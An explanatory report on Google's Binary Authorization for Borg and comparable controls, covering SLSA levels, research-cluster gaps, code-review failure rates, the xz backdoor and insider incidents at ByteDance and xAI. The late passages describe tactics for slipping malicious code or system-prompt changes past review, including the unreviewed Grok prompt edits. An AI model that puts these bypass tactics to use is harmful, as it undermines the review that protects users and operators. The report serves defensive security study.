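Some workloads are left out of BAB because it would slow them down too much. Czapiński and Wolafka, both engineers at Google, write in *Workload Security Rings* (2023) that BAB suits mature products but greatly slows the early development of new systems and experiments such as adjusting a machine learning model. They conclude that some workloads will always run without it.

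Those workloads can endanger others even if they have no access to sensitive data themselves. Borg normally places many programs on each machine and relies on the operating system to keep them apart. An unreviewed program could exploit a flaw in the operating system to take control of the machine, then hijack a more sensitive program running there. Google therefore sorts workloads into four classes and restricts where each may run:

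| Class | Typical workloads | Protection | Permitted machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Systems critical to all of Google's security, such as identity management | BAB | Foundational machines only |
| Sensitive | Services that hold user data or could cause widespread outages | BAB | Production machines only |
| Hardened | Supporting work that isn't critical to security | BAB or a sandbox | Production or development machines |
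| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | None required | Development machines only |

A sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the machine around it, is enough for a hardened workload because Google's main concern there is protecting neighbouring programs. A sensitive workload needs BAB because Google must also be confident that the program handles its data correctly. Sandboxing also reduces efficiency, by up to a double-digit percentage according to Czapiński and Wolafka, depending on the workload and the type of sandbox.

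Google lets hardened workloads run on both production and development machines, which helps it use spare capacity but could give an attacker a route between the two. Google therefore prevents hardened workloads from starting new jobs, so an intruder who hijacks one on a development machine can't use it to launch a program on a production machine. Czapiński and Wolafka write that engineers may temporarily lift the restrictions on where workloads run if a sudden surge in demand threatens an outage.

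Coverage appears to have grown. In June 2024, Google wrote that many services besides the foundational ones used the highest levels of BAB and of its controls on administrative access. By June 2026, Google had changed this to most production services. Neither version gives a percentage, and even a high one could mislead if the exceptions included a few services with access to a lot of data. Among identities with access to sensitive data, the share for which Borg enforces the default policy would be a better measure of protection against insiders, but Google hasn't published it.

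## What did it take to put existing services under the rule, at Google and elsewhere?

Google had most of the parts of BAB in place before it added the check. According to Google's paper, most teams already used the same source repository, review process, build system and way of deploying software. Engineers were also used to having their code reviewed, so the company could add a check at the end without changing much that they would notice. The mail team in the earlier examples, whose fixes already went through a colleague's review and the central build service, would have had little to change. Teams that still launched programs built on their own machines would have been harder to bring under the rule.

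Google also had service identities that BAB could attach policies to. For companies that can't adopt service identities directly, Google suggests an interim step: finding other ways to protect the tokens that programs use to identify themselves.

A company needs a formal review process before its clusters can sensibly refuse unreviewed code. Spradlin and colleagues advise securing one part of the process at a time, because a fault in a new control can slow engineers down and, at worst, cause an outage. They also suggest requiring automated builds and deployments for all new projects, since adding automation to an existing system is often hard.

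### Volunteers first, then a mandate

Before making enforcement mandatory, Google asked for volunteers among a handful of service owners who saw an immediate benefit in it and were willing to give feedback. It then set up a formal change management team to track the work and named an accountable owner in each product team to carry it out. Google writes that finding these accountable owners affected the mandate's success more than anything else. That is plausible, because a central security team could build the check but would struggle to know which of a product's jobs people still launched by hand, or what would break if Borg refused to run them.

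The paper doesn't name the volunteers or give their reasons, but it calls compliance "a great motivator". Google's financial reporting systems must comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law on corporate accounting. A company subject to this law needs to show that it controls changes to the software behind its accounts. Before BAB, Google had a system that helped staff verify this manually. Once a service had a BAB policy that required reviewed code and configuration, a computer could perform many of the same checks, and the compliance team could cover more services.

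The conformance results that Google publishes internally gave teams a common vocabulary for discussing data protection and reduced the back-and-forth when one team wanted to use another's data. They may also have put some pressure on teams that were slow to adopt the rule.

Google hasn't published how long the transition took, how many services had to change or how much engineering time the changes required. Another company can therefore copy the order of the steps but can't use Google's experience to estimate how much time and work its own transition would take.

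### What went wrong at Google's scale

Google's early system produced the refusal message about 497,129 records because it looked up provenance in a database by the file's hash. Many builds include an empty file in their output, and every empty file has the same hash. According to Spradlin and colleagues, the database accumulated millions of records for that hash.

To approve such a file, the policy engine had to search for any record that satisfied the policy, so the time for a check grew with the number of records. Some checks exceeded the 100-millisecond target by several orders of magnitude. (Three orders would be 100 seconds.)

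The build system uploaded each provenance record to the database separately from the program, and an upload could fail without anyone noticing. Borg would then refuse to run a properly built program, and the engineer couldn't see why. Google could have made each build wait for its upload to finish, but then a database fault would have stopped builds as well. Spradlin and colleagues advise sending the provenance along with the program, which avoids both problems.

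They apply the same reasoning to policies and advise that only one should govern any deployment, because with two, engineers have to know whether a job must satisfy both or just one. Google's decision to replace its flexible policy language with a very limited one also makes more sense given the rollout. Thousands of engineers would first encounter the check when it refused a job, and if the system couldn't explain the rule, there would have been many support requests and perhaps many overrides.

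The three sets of logs that Google had to join matter most for existing services, because a team needs complete records of its running jobs before turning on enforcement.

### Why long monitoring proved costly

During a dry run, the cluster logs violations but lets the jobs keep running, so fixing them falls to someone other than the engineer who submitted the job. If the cluster rejected the job, that engineer would have to fix it straight away. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google's early monitoring exposed problems such as outdated software, and that the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. This is why Google now keeps the dry run brief for new projects, though existing projects still need cleaning up.

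Lees and Chuvakin mix BAB with the product that Google Cloud sells, so this lesson could come from the internal rollout, from work on the product, or from both. They also drew on an episode of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2022) whose guest was a Google Cloud product manager. Google's paper on BAB reports the volunteers and the mandate but doesn't mention a costly period of monitoring.

The product, Binary Authorization, works mainly by checking signatures. A customer chooses which signatures a container image must carry, and the cluster refuses any image that lacks a required signature. For example, the build system might sign an image to show that it built it, and a vulnerability scanner might sign it after a successful scan. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust*, the post that introduced the product for the company's Kubernetes service, gives much the same reason for it as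 Google gives for BAB, which is to guard against insiders and accidental deployments. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization*, the product page, also lists a dry run, an emergency override and a log of failed deployments.

A customer can therefore buy much of the technology, but not the uniform engineering practice that made it easy to install at Google. Lees and Chuvakin say that enforcing such rules across teams that use different tools is "a huge challenge". They recommend that one central team control the route to production and write policies for whole parts of the organisation, so that the rules apply to each new project from the start.

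### Extending the check beyond Borg

BAB originally covered only Borg jobs whose developers used Google's standard repository, build system and packaging. Google has since added support for other environments and tools. The Chrome team had its own build system, and its browser runs on users' computers, where Borg can't check it. *The Chromium Chronicle #23* (Mukherjee, 2021) explains that from 2020 Chrome's build system produced signed provenance for each build, which a policy engine checks before Google signs the browser. A Borg job that fails its check gets no certificate, while a Chrome build that fails is left unsigned, and operating systems such as macOS block software without a valid signature.

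Chrome's choke point is the signing service, which suggests that a company can copy the idea without Borg, but it still needs something that every program requires and only a central system can grant.

### A standard for everyone else

When Google turned BAB's ideas into SLSA in 2021, the standard had a single set of four levels, and the top level required two people to review every change. The project removed the source code requirements for version 1.0 to concentrate on builds. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and brings them back as a separate source track, while tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development (SLSA, 2025).

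| Level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build 0 | Nothing | No guarantee |
| Build 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service that signs the provenance | Detects tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | Builds isolated from one another and from the signing key | Protects against tampering during the build |
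| Source 1 | A version control system | Identifies each version of the code exactly |
| Source 2 | A permanent history, with a signed record of each change | Shows who changed what, and when |
| Source 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules | Shows which rules applied to each change |
| Source 4 | Agreement of two trusted people to every change on protected branches | Makes it harder for one insider to change the code alone |

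A program can reach Build Level 3 even if only its author has read the code. That was less of a problem for BAB, because Google's repository already required review. Another company would need both Build Level 3 and Source Level 4 to get roughly the assurances about code that Google's default policy relies on.

At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requirements require approval of the final version of a change, so an author who edits the code after approval needs another review. Approval for one branch, or line of development, doesn't normally carry over to another. A trusted person must be human, so an automated reviewer doesn't count. However, an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from review, such as a program that updates dependencies, if no single person can control the robot's identity or code.

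The published text of version 1.2 requires the source control system to issue a signed summary of the level that each version of the code has reached, but the list of permitted values stops at Level 3. A company that enforces two-person review would apparently have to record it under its own label.

SLSA makes some allowance for existing software. When a company puts a branch under the source track, it makes claims only about changes from that point on. The mail team could start today without reviewing its whole program again, though any malicious change from last year would remain in the code. If the team switches a rule off for a week and somebody adds code meanwhile, its record for that rule starts over.

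A program's build level also doesn't depend on the levels of the libraries it uses. Otherwise, to reach a given level, every team would have to wait for its suppliers, and their suppliers, to reach it first. The SLSA specification attributes this choice to experience deploying other security controls across Google. Similarly, Build Level 2 lets a company move its teams onto a shared build service while specialists are still hardening it.

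Even the highest levels leave out parts of BAB. Each organisation decides when to verify a program and what happens if verification fails. Neither track requires review of the settings a program starts with, or ties a level to permission to read data.

Even the published levels have proved difficult to adopt. *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises Tamanna and colleagues' analysis of more than a thousand GitHub issues about SLSA. They found that adoption was limited, mainly because the framework was complex to implement and its guidelines unclear.

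*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from ten practitioners at eight companies, who met in September 2025. Many were unsure how to interpret the levels. They struggled to verify large volumes of provenance across several systems and to replace signing keys regularly. They also often couldn't establish which workload had run a build, which is a newer gap. The group was small and spoke anonymously, but its difficulties match the list of things Google had in place before it started. The participants also agreed that orders from management don't last unless developers think the practice is worthwhile, which fits Google's decision to begin with volunteers.

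According to SLSA, developers who build on GitHub can currently reach Build Level 3 only by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own. This reduces the number of people who can tamper with a build, but everyone then has to trust whoever controls the shared procedure.

### Block's check on Kubernetes

Block, an American financial technology company, built its own check because Kubernetes by default will run any image it can fetch. Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* lists among the motives the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was also a motive at Google, and the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Block also wanted to avoid a commercial product priced by the number of machines. It already ran an admission controller, a program that Kubernetes calls before it starts anything, to check workloads' security settings. Block added image verification to that controller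 rather than run a second one that could also halt the cluster.

Suppose an engineer at Block asks Kubernetes to start a new version of a payments service. The controller lists the images involved and skips any that are exempt or come from an approved repository. For each remaining image, it uses the storage location to determine which build system should have signed it. It then fetches the signature and checks it against that system's key, which is held in Amazon's key management service. A valid signature also protects facts about the build, including the source repository, the exact version of the code, the branch and the name of the build system. Block's policy can then accept or reject the image based on those facts.

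The controller has a hard limit of 10 seconds to verify all the images in a request, which isn't directly comparable to Google's 100-millisecond target for a single check. Block's check is slow partly because it depends on outside services, and a large release can start hundreds of copies of the same program within seconds. The controller therefore verifies images in parallel and caches each result for an hour. Caching is safe when the request identifies an image by its hash, as in Block's example, but it would be riskier with a label such as "latest", because somebody could attach the label to a different image within the hour.

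If the check can't finish, Kubernetes normally refuses the request. Even then, Block lets the parts of the cluster that Kubernetes itself needs start unchecked, which triggers an alert. Block also distinguishes a bad signature from a temporary network fault, so that a brief outage doesn't leave a good image blocked for an hour. Google gave up flexibility in its rules to get clear refusals. Block writes its rules in Rego, a general-purpose policy language, and tries to keep refusals clear by returning a specific error for each kind of failure.

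### Shopify's signing service

Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, used Google Cloud for enforcement and built its own service, Voucher, to decide what to sign. Shopify released it as open source in December 2018. Each build pipeline sends Voucher the location of the image it has just produced. Voucher then runs a series of checks and signs the image with a different key for each check the image passes.

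One check confirms that the image was built from code in a repository that Shopify owns. Others can verify which system built the image, reject images with many known vulnerabilities, or look for approvals of the code on GitHub. The managers of each cluster decide which signatures to require. They might require proof of approval and a clean vulnerability scan for a cluster subject to compliance rules, but much less for one used for experiments. Teams outside security don't have to manage any keys.

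This makes it fairly easy to bring existing services in. Shopify can introduce a new check, see which images receive its signature, and only then require that signature on a particular cluster. The weakness is that the strictness depends on where a program runs. If an experiment on a cluster with looser rules can reach the same customer database as a production service, the production cluster's rules don't protect that database from the experiment.

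### How close do they come to BAB?

| | BAB's default policy | Block | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the program | Signed provenance | Signature and signed facts about the build | One signature per check passed |
| Evidence of review | Source location where submission generally requires approval | Branch name, if the policy uses it | Approvals on GitHub, if the cluster requires them |
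| What selects the rule | Service identity | Location of the image, with further rules for each platform | Cluster |
| Start-up settings | Must go through review | Separate checks for unsafe settings | Not part of the signature |
| Link to data | A job that fails gets no certificate | None described | None described |

Shopify's optional code review check is more direct than Google's default, because Voucher verifies the approvals themselves, while BAB accepts code from a location where somebody should have approved it. Block could get a similar result to BAB by accepting only images built from a branch where two people must approve changes. It mentions this possibility, but the tests it describes cover wrong keys, missing signatures and the wrong build system, not the wrong branch. Without such a rule, Block can use a valid signature to verify which system built an image, but not whether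 anyone besides the author read the code.

A check for the expected builder would also have accepted the malicious TanStack packages. SLSA notes that the release runs that published them had ended in failure, and an alert on failed runs that publish packages could have caught this within minutes. Requiring source records as well as build provenance would address a different problem, where an attacker gets malicious code into the repository without proper review.

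The larger difference is that Google's controller both checks the program and issues the certificate it needs to access data stores. Block and Shopify describe checks on whether an image may start. If their databases accept a password or token that an engineer can copy, she can use it from her laptop without submitting an image. A company can close this gap by issuing credentials only to workloads that have passed the check and making its data stores accept only those credentials. That would probably take much longer than installing the admission check, since every existing data store would have to change.

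Neither company has an equivalent of Google's rule on configuration, so an engineer could start an approved image with an altered setting, such as the backup address in the mail example. Block's controller separately checks for settings that break its security rules, but a setting can satisfy those rules and still send data to the wrong place.

### When the code arrives after the check

All of these systems depend on the program the cluster admits being the one that does the work, which is often not the case on research clusters. Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use, normally takes a short script listing the machines a researcher wants and the commands to run on them. One of those commands might start a Python file in her own folder on shared storage.

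The operators of a Slurm cluster can add a plugin that inspects job scripts and rejects some of them, but a script may contain little more than a command to run `train.py`. When a researcher submits a script, Slurm saves a copy of it but not of the files it refers to, so she can change `train.py` while the job waits in the queue. She can also request an interactive session and type her commands once it starts, so there is no program to check in advance.

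Slurm also normally runs a job under the account of the person who submitted it, so the job can open any file that person can, whether or not its code was reviewed. BAB depends on giving a service access that its individual engineers don't have. Checking the program would therefore achieve little on such a cluster until its operators separated a job's access from that of the person who submitted it.

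Ray, an open-source system for spreading Python programs across many machines, also lets unreviewed code run with permissions granted to reviewed code. Suppose a team puts Ray in a container image, has a colleague review it and builds it on a trusted service. The Kubernetes admission controller approves the image, and Kubernetes starts it with permission to read a set of model weights. A researcher then sends the running Ray cluster a function she has just written. Ray executes the function on machines that already have that permission, and the admission controller does not check it.

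Ray's developers intend it to run whatever code it is given. Its security documentation says that Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that is a tuning experiment or an attempt to install malicious software. Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs on the same cluster from one another. Google Cloud's advice on securing Ray warned that it had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could send a request to the cluster's head could run arbitrary code. Requiring users to log in would let fewer people do this, but it wouldn't check the code they submit.

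Borg wouldn't automatically solve this either. If a reviewed job accepts and runs new code from its users, BAB's check at launch covers only the code that accepts it. Spradlin and colleagues explicitly exclude changes after deployment from their advice. To extend the rule to Ray, a company would have to either add a second check where Ray receives a function or admit only jobs whose complete code is already in the image. The latter would be simpler to enforce, but researchers would have to rebuild the image for every edit.

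A company can also limit what late-arriving code can reach. Ray's documentation recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation, so a cluster that accepts unreviewed functions could run without access to the weights. Ray is also developing sandboxes, still an alpha feature in 2026, that run untrusted code, including code written by AI models, behind an additional barrier on the same machines. A sandbox can isolate a function from the rest of the machine, but if the experiment needs the weights, someone has to give the function access to them.

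## Which attacks and mistakes does the rule stop, and which does it miss?

Google hasn't published figures on how many jobs BAB has blocked, how many of those were attacks, or how many incidents have happened despite it. When it announced the system in 2019, Google wrote that BAB had helped it reduce insider risk and "prevent possible attacks", but gave no examples. The case for BAB therefore rests mostly on whether the design makes sense, and partly on Google's decision to keep using it.

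BAB was in use by 2013, and Lees and Chuvakin described it as still in use in November 2025. This is decent evidence that BAB doesn't make launching jobs too difficult, since Google is unlikely to have kept it for 12 years if it did. It is weaker evidence that BAB improves security, because BAB also automates compliance work and Google might keep it for that reason alone.

A count of blocked jobs wouldn't settle the question either. Most would probably be honest mistakes, and the count would leave out employees whom the check deterred from submitting a job. A better test would be to have trusted staff try to get planted code past the check, and to publish how often they succeed. Google hasn't released such results for BAB.

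### What the design should stop

Spradlin and colleagues list threats in their chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Google's 2020 book, and match each one to a defence. Their advice is for companies in general. The right-hand column below applies it to a service for which Borg enforces BAB's default policy.

| Threat | Defence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer accidentally builds from unreviewed code | Central builds from the official repository | Prevents it |
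| An attacker deploys an altered program that copies customers' passwords | Proof of where the program came from | Prevents it, but an attacker who uses the emergency override only leaves a trace |
| An engineer turns on a test feature in a live service | Review of configuration | Prevents unreviewed changes to the settings it covers |
| An attacker opens a storage area to outsiders | Review of access lists, which only the deployment system may change | Prevents one person from doing it alone, if the company extends the rule to access lists |
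| An attacker steals the key that signs build records | Key storage that only the build system can use | Makes theft harder, but a forged record would pass |
| An attacker gets the build system to use a compiler that adds malicious code | Review of the choice of compiler | Raises the cost |
| An engineer deploys an old version with a known flaw | A recent security scan | Prevents it for flaws the scanner detects, if the team adds this rule |
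| An engineer submits a change with an accidental flaw | Review and automated tests | Makes it less likely |
| An attacker submits a backdoor for review | Review | Raises the cost and the chance of detection |

BAB works best when a computer can tell a bad job from an approved one, for example by a wrong hash or source location. It gives much less protection when the approved code is itself the problem.

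A stolen signing key would be especially serious because the thief could use it to sign a false record that Borg would accept. The record could combine the hash of her own program with the mail server's source location, and the daily check would probably find nothing wrong afterwards. Spradlin and colleagues recommend a key store that supports replacing keys regularly, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful.

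Review makes a backdoor harder to introduce. The mail engineer from the earlier examples can't just submit a program called "copier", because a reviewer would probably ask what it is for. She would do better to weaken the mail server slightly, perhaps by leaving out a permission check in a rarely used function, and exploit the weakness later from outside. That takes more skill and time, and the repository records the change under her name. If a colleague spots the missing check, though, the engineer can say she forgot it.

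### How often do reviewers notice?

Experiments with planted flaws suggest that reviewers miss many of them. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. At least three years of professional experience was reported for 105 of them. Each person's copy contained one of two security flaws. One let an outsider insert commands into a database query, which is a textbook attack. The other let users gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

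After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again. Sixty people, or 41%, still didn't find it. Participants were much better at spotting the textbook attack than the negative number, which is discouraging because an insider can choose the less familiar kind of flaw.

In the follow-up experiment *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a code change with two planted flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. One group received no special instructions, a second was asked to focus on security, and two more got the same request plus a security checklist. One of the checklists was tailored to the flaws in the code. The request to focus on security made participants eight times as likely to detect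 the flaws, but neither checklist brought a significant further improvement.

These rates don't transfer directly to Google. The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code online with nothing at stake, whereas a colleague on the mail team would know the program and have to deal with the consequences of the change. On the other hand, nobody had disguised the flaws to deceive a particular reviewer. The second experiment suggests a simple improvement to a system like BAB: telling reviewers when a change will run under an identity with access to sensitive data.

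Evidence from real projects is consistent with this, though it measures detection less directly. *SeRe* (2026), which introduces a collection of security-related reviews, cites a finding by Di Biase and colleagues that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, addressed security. This figure doesn't show how many security problems reviewers missed, since many changes may have raised no security question. *SeRe* also cites Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers made little difference. It is harder for a policy to require careful reading than a second approval.

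*The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind and mainly help spread knowledge and keep code maintainable. The paper may stress such findings because they support its argument that AI agents should replace human inspection. However, in *CyberDual* (2026), AI reviewers caught most but not all of the attacks that other AI systems had planted in real software.

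Researchers once sent Linux developers patches containing intentional vulnerabilities. According to a 2021 summary by Google, two-person review caught most of them but not all.

How well imperfect review deters an insider depends on what happens after a reviewer catches her. In the 2021 experiment, 59% of participants found the flaw at the first or second attempt. If reviewers caught 59% of an insider's planted flaws, each flaw would have a 41% chance of getting through. If she could pass off each failure as an honest mistake and try again, she would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one of three flaws through, assuming the reviews were independent. Review deters a patient attacker much better if somebody also notices when the same engineer keeps making security mistakes.

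### When the second person is no obstacle

Two people who agree to cause harm can meet every requirement in the default policy. A superseded draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* puts collusion outside the standard's scope because it treats agreement between two trusted people as a proxy for the organisation's intent. The draft also leaves out of scope cases where reviewers approve changes without reading them or where an author tricks them with harmless-looking code.

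Google uses multi-party authorisation, which requires another authorised person to approve an action, in its administrative controls as well as in code review. Both uses are equally vulnerable to collusion. An audit by somebody outside the pair can help. Google explains in the book's chapter on limiting access that it divides this work between teammates and a central team. Teammates review uses of emergency access because they know enough to notice when a colleague keeps opening something she shouldn't need. The central team looks for outside attackers, who may do one slightly odd thing in each of several teams. Either kind of audit could miss two teammates who cover for each other, but both make collusion harder.

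An outsider who steals two employees' accounts can get past the rule, just as two colluding employees can. According to Google, the approvers in a large organisation usually all work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into several. For very risky operations, Google suggests also having the requester confirm the request on a separate, well-protected phone, so that an attacker who controls only her computer can't complete it. A malicious employee would still confirm her own request, so Google recommends combining this check with approval by a colleague.

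One person might also hold two accounts and use one to approve changes from the other. To prevent this, SLSA's draft requires the organisation to match accounts to real people and count approvals by person.

Careless approval is probably more common than collusion. Spradlin and colleagues write that a reviewer must understand a change and its implications, or ask the author to explain them, because otherwise review becomes "rubber-stamping". Social pressure makes this worse, since an engineer may not feel able to refuse a request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over her desk. Google warns that multi-party authorisation has little value unless people can say no. It suggests letting approvers report a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type, or a sample of them.

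Even a careful reviewer may never be shown the malicious code. SLSA's draft describes an author who submits two changes together, where the first adds malicious code and the second removes it. The reviewer sees only the combined result, which looks harmless, and the author then builds from the version in between. The remedy is to count a version as reviewed only if somebody looked at that exact version. In another example, a repository exempts documentation from review and identifies it by file extension, so an attacker submits a malicious program called `evil.md`.

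A third trick relies on files that people can't read. If an author replaces a large data file, the review tool may show only that its hash has changed, so the reviewer can't judge whether the change is harmful. SLSA's remedy is to show the reviewer the difference in content or other information that allows an informed decision. That is feasible for a table of settings but much harder for model weights, which even an expert can't read as instructions.

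### Code that outsiders wrote

A backdoor discovered in March 2024 shows how much harm a trusted outsider can do. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project since 2021, gained the trust of its overstretched maintainer and become a maintainer too. Jia Tan then released two versions containing a backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on affected machines.

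Jia Tan had split the backdoor into two parts. The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files that a reviewer couldn't read. The script that activated it was only in the release packages Jia Tan prepared. A rule that programs must come from a trusted build of the repository would have exposed this split, because the script wasn't in the repository. But it wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan for long, since Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have added the script there too.

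A company with BAB would face the same attack when it imported the tool. Google admits that it often lacks equivalent review of changes by outside developers. It checks that an import is appropriate, and gives the latest version as an example. For several weeks in early 2024, the latest version of xz Utils contained the backdoor. If an engineer had imported that version and a colleague had approved the import, the central build service would have compiled it and signed an accurate record.

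Google advises companies to start by keeping all their third-party code in one repository and regularly vetting it against their security requirements. This would let a company find within minutes which of its programs contained a bad version, which is useful after a discovery like Freund's but less likely to lead to one. Limits on remote logins might also have reduced the damage from the xz Utils backdoor, which worked through SSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux machines.

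SLSA's draft mentions xz only as a possible addition to its list of threats from a program's own producer. It describes controls on writing and reviewing code as likely to be largely ineffective against these threats, because the attackers are the people who operate the controls.

### After the job has started

A reviewed program can become dangerous because of the data it reads. For example, an outsider might find a flaw in a service that converts users' videos, then upload a video that exploits the flaw and makes the program follow the outsider's instructions. The job would still have the certificate that Borg issued at launch, so other services would keep accepting its requests.

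Google says BAB isn't enough for programs that process untrusted data, and also requires them to run in a sandbox. Czapiński and Wolafka give video encoding and hosting other people's code as examples. The sandbox makes it harder for a hijacked program to take over its machine, but the program may still misuse any data the service is allowed to read. In the video example, the sandbox would protect a neighbouring mail server better than it would protect other users' videos. Giving such a service access to as little data as possible limits what a hijacked program can misuse.

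BAB doesn't check a script that a reviewed program downloads and runs after launch, just as it doesn't check functions sent to a running Ray cluster. Google's requirement that untrusted code run in a sandbox would limit the damage.

Google warns that an engineer who can log in to a machine could also alter a program while it runs there, steal its credentials or install something that lets her return later. BAB's daily check might not detect this, because it compares jobs with their policies and doesn't examine what a program is doing in memory.

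Google removed the access in stages. It first put all SSH logins under central monitoring, with software that looked for malicious commands. Google found this inadequate on its own because monitoring detects commands only after they run, and a skilled attacker can disguise them. It then removed direct logins to production machines for most of its staff. Teams with a few predictable tasks received tools that can do only those tasks. Teams with less predictable needs send commands through a trusted intermediary, which can require a colleague's approval for each one.

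A few teams that work on low-level systems can still log in, but only with approval. The one exception is when Google has locked itself out of its own machines. It keeps the keys for this offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session when someone uses them.

### Two incidents at AI companies

In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern who had allegedly tampered with code for an AI training project over two months. Whether BAB would have stopped him depends on how he did it, and ByteDance hasn't published a technical account.

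If he submitted altered programs of his own, the requirement for submitted code would have meant he needed a colleague's approval for each change. If he edited files on shared storage that other people's training jobs loaded, the same requirement would have protected those jobs only if they carried all their code in images with fixed hashes. If he stopped other people's jobs, no rule about code would have prevented it, and the company would have needed limits on who could control those jobs.

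Review might not have been enough even in the most favourable case. Training code contains many numbers that researchers adjust by trial and error, such as how strongly the model responds to each batch of data. A bad value can ruin a training run without looking malicious, so a reviewer who wasn't expecting sabotage could easily approve it. Google's exception for iterative machine learning work might also have exempted this project from human review. Still, a permanent record of who changed what would probably have helped colleagues trace the failures sooner.

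BAB's rule on configuration more closely fits what happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on X. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. It said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, and promised further checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.

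It was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help.

A system prompt is configuration, since it changes how a program behaves without changing the program. BAB's default policy would require the prompt to be reviewed and submitted if the job received it at launch. xAI says that it already had a review process in May, but that somebody could change the live prompt without going through it. Google designed BAB to prevent this kind of bypass.

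The rule would have been enough only if the cluster also checked the prompt. Companies often keep prompts in a separate store so they can update a chatbot within minutes, without restarting it. Borg would then check the program that reads the prompt but not the prompt itself. To close the gap, xAI would have to make the store accept changes only from a deployment system that requires review, as Spradlin and colleagues recommend for access lists. A reviewer would have had a good chance of catching either change, because prompts are written in plain language and both instructions were obviously political.

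## Why does Google exempt machine learning experiments from human review?

According to Google's paper on BAB, iterative development of machine learning code and high-frequency data analysis don't suit human review before deployment. Google writes that it has "alternative controls that compensate for human review" for this work, but in the two-sentence passage it doesn't explain the exemption or describe the controls. In both kinds of work, somebody writes a little code, runs it, looks at the result and then decides what to write next.

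A separate exception lets some new systems and experiments run without BAB because BAB would slow them down. Google's June 2024 paper on production services specifies experiments with no sensitive data, such as an attempt to find a better way to encode public data.

| | Machine learning exemption | Exception for early work |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Iterative machine learning development, high-frequency data analysis | New systems in their early stages, experiments |
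| What Google leaves out | Human review before deployment | BAB as a whole |
| Limit on data | None stated | No sensitive data, at least for experiments |
| Protection instead | Unnamed "alternative controls" | Separate machines |

A machine learning job that skips human review could still need a trusted build and a record of its source, but Google doesn't say whether these jobs do.

Google's exception for early work probably wouldn't cover an AI developer's experiment that reads the weights of an unreleased model. Google requires BAB for any identity with access to user data or "any other sensitive information", and its definition of insider risk includes proprietary business data. Google doesn't mention weights, but they would presumably count. If they do, the experiment would need a different exception, and the comparison with AI labs depends on controls that Google hasn't described.

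### What Google has said since

Google's 2025 guidance on its Secure AI Framework, a list of AI risks and the controls that address them, adds little to the BAB paper's two sentences about alternative controls. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Beanish include a directly relevant control: a company should be able to verify that nobody has tampered with the data, models and code behind its AI, during development as well as deployment. They explain how Google does this for its own models by linking to its general description of software development and to the BAB paper.

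Curry and Beanish also recommend minimizing internal access to weights. They offer customers the option of a security perimeter that blocks data transfers to services outside it. This could partly make up for missing review, because it limits where a job can send the weights, whatever its code does. They don't say that Google's own researchers work inside such a perimeter, but they were writing for companies that use or adapt models on Google Cloud, so the omission is weak evidence about Google's research clusters.

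Google hasn't said which machine learning projects qualify for the exemption, who approves them, whether they may use sensitive data, or whether anyone reads the code after the job has run.

### What runs on a research cluster

Published records from AI clusters help explain why review is difficult. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyses 11 months of data from two clusters at Meta with about 24,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training. Researchers submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller one. Over 90% of jobs needed less than one server, and more than 40% ran on a single GPU, either for development or to evaluate a model. On the larger cluster, 24% of jobs ended because the program failed.

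*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers 684,000 GPU jobs run on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory between March and August 2023, or about 3,700 a day. The median job lasted two minutes, and about 40% of jobs failed.

A more recent figure comes from Poolside, an American company that develops AI models for programming. Its co-chief executive, Eiso Kant, said in Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 podcast interview, that fewer than 70 researchers ran perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, or roughly 5 to 10 a day each. Similar rates occur outside AI companies. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports 7,399 jobs from 150 users in ten days on a university cluster, about five per user per day, with chemists among the heaviest users.

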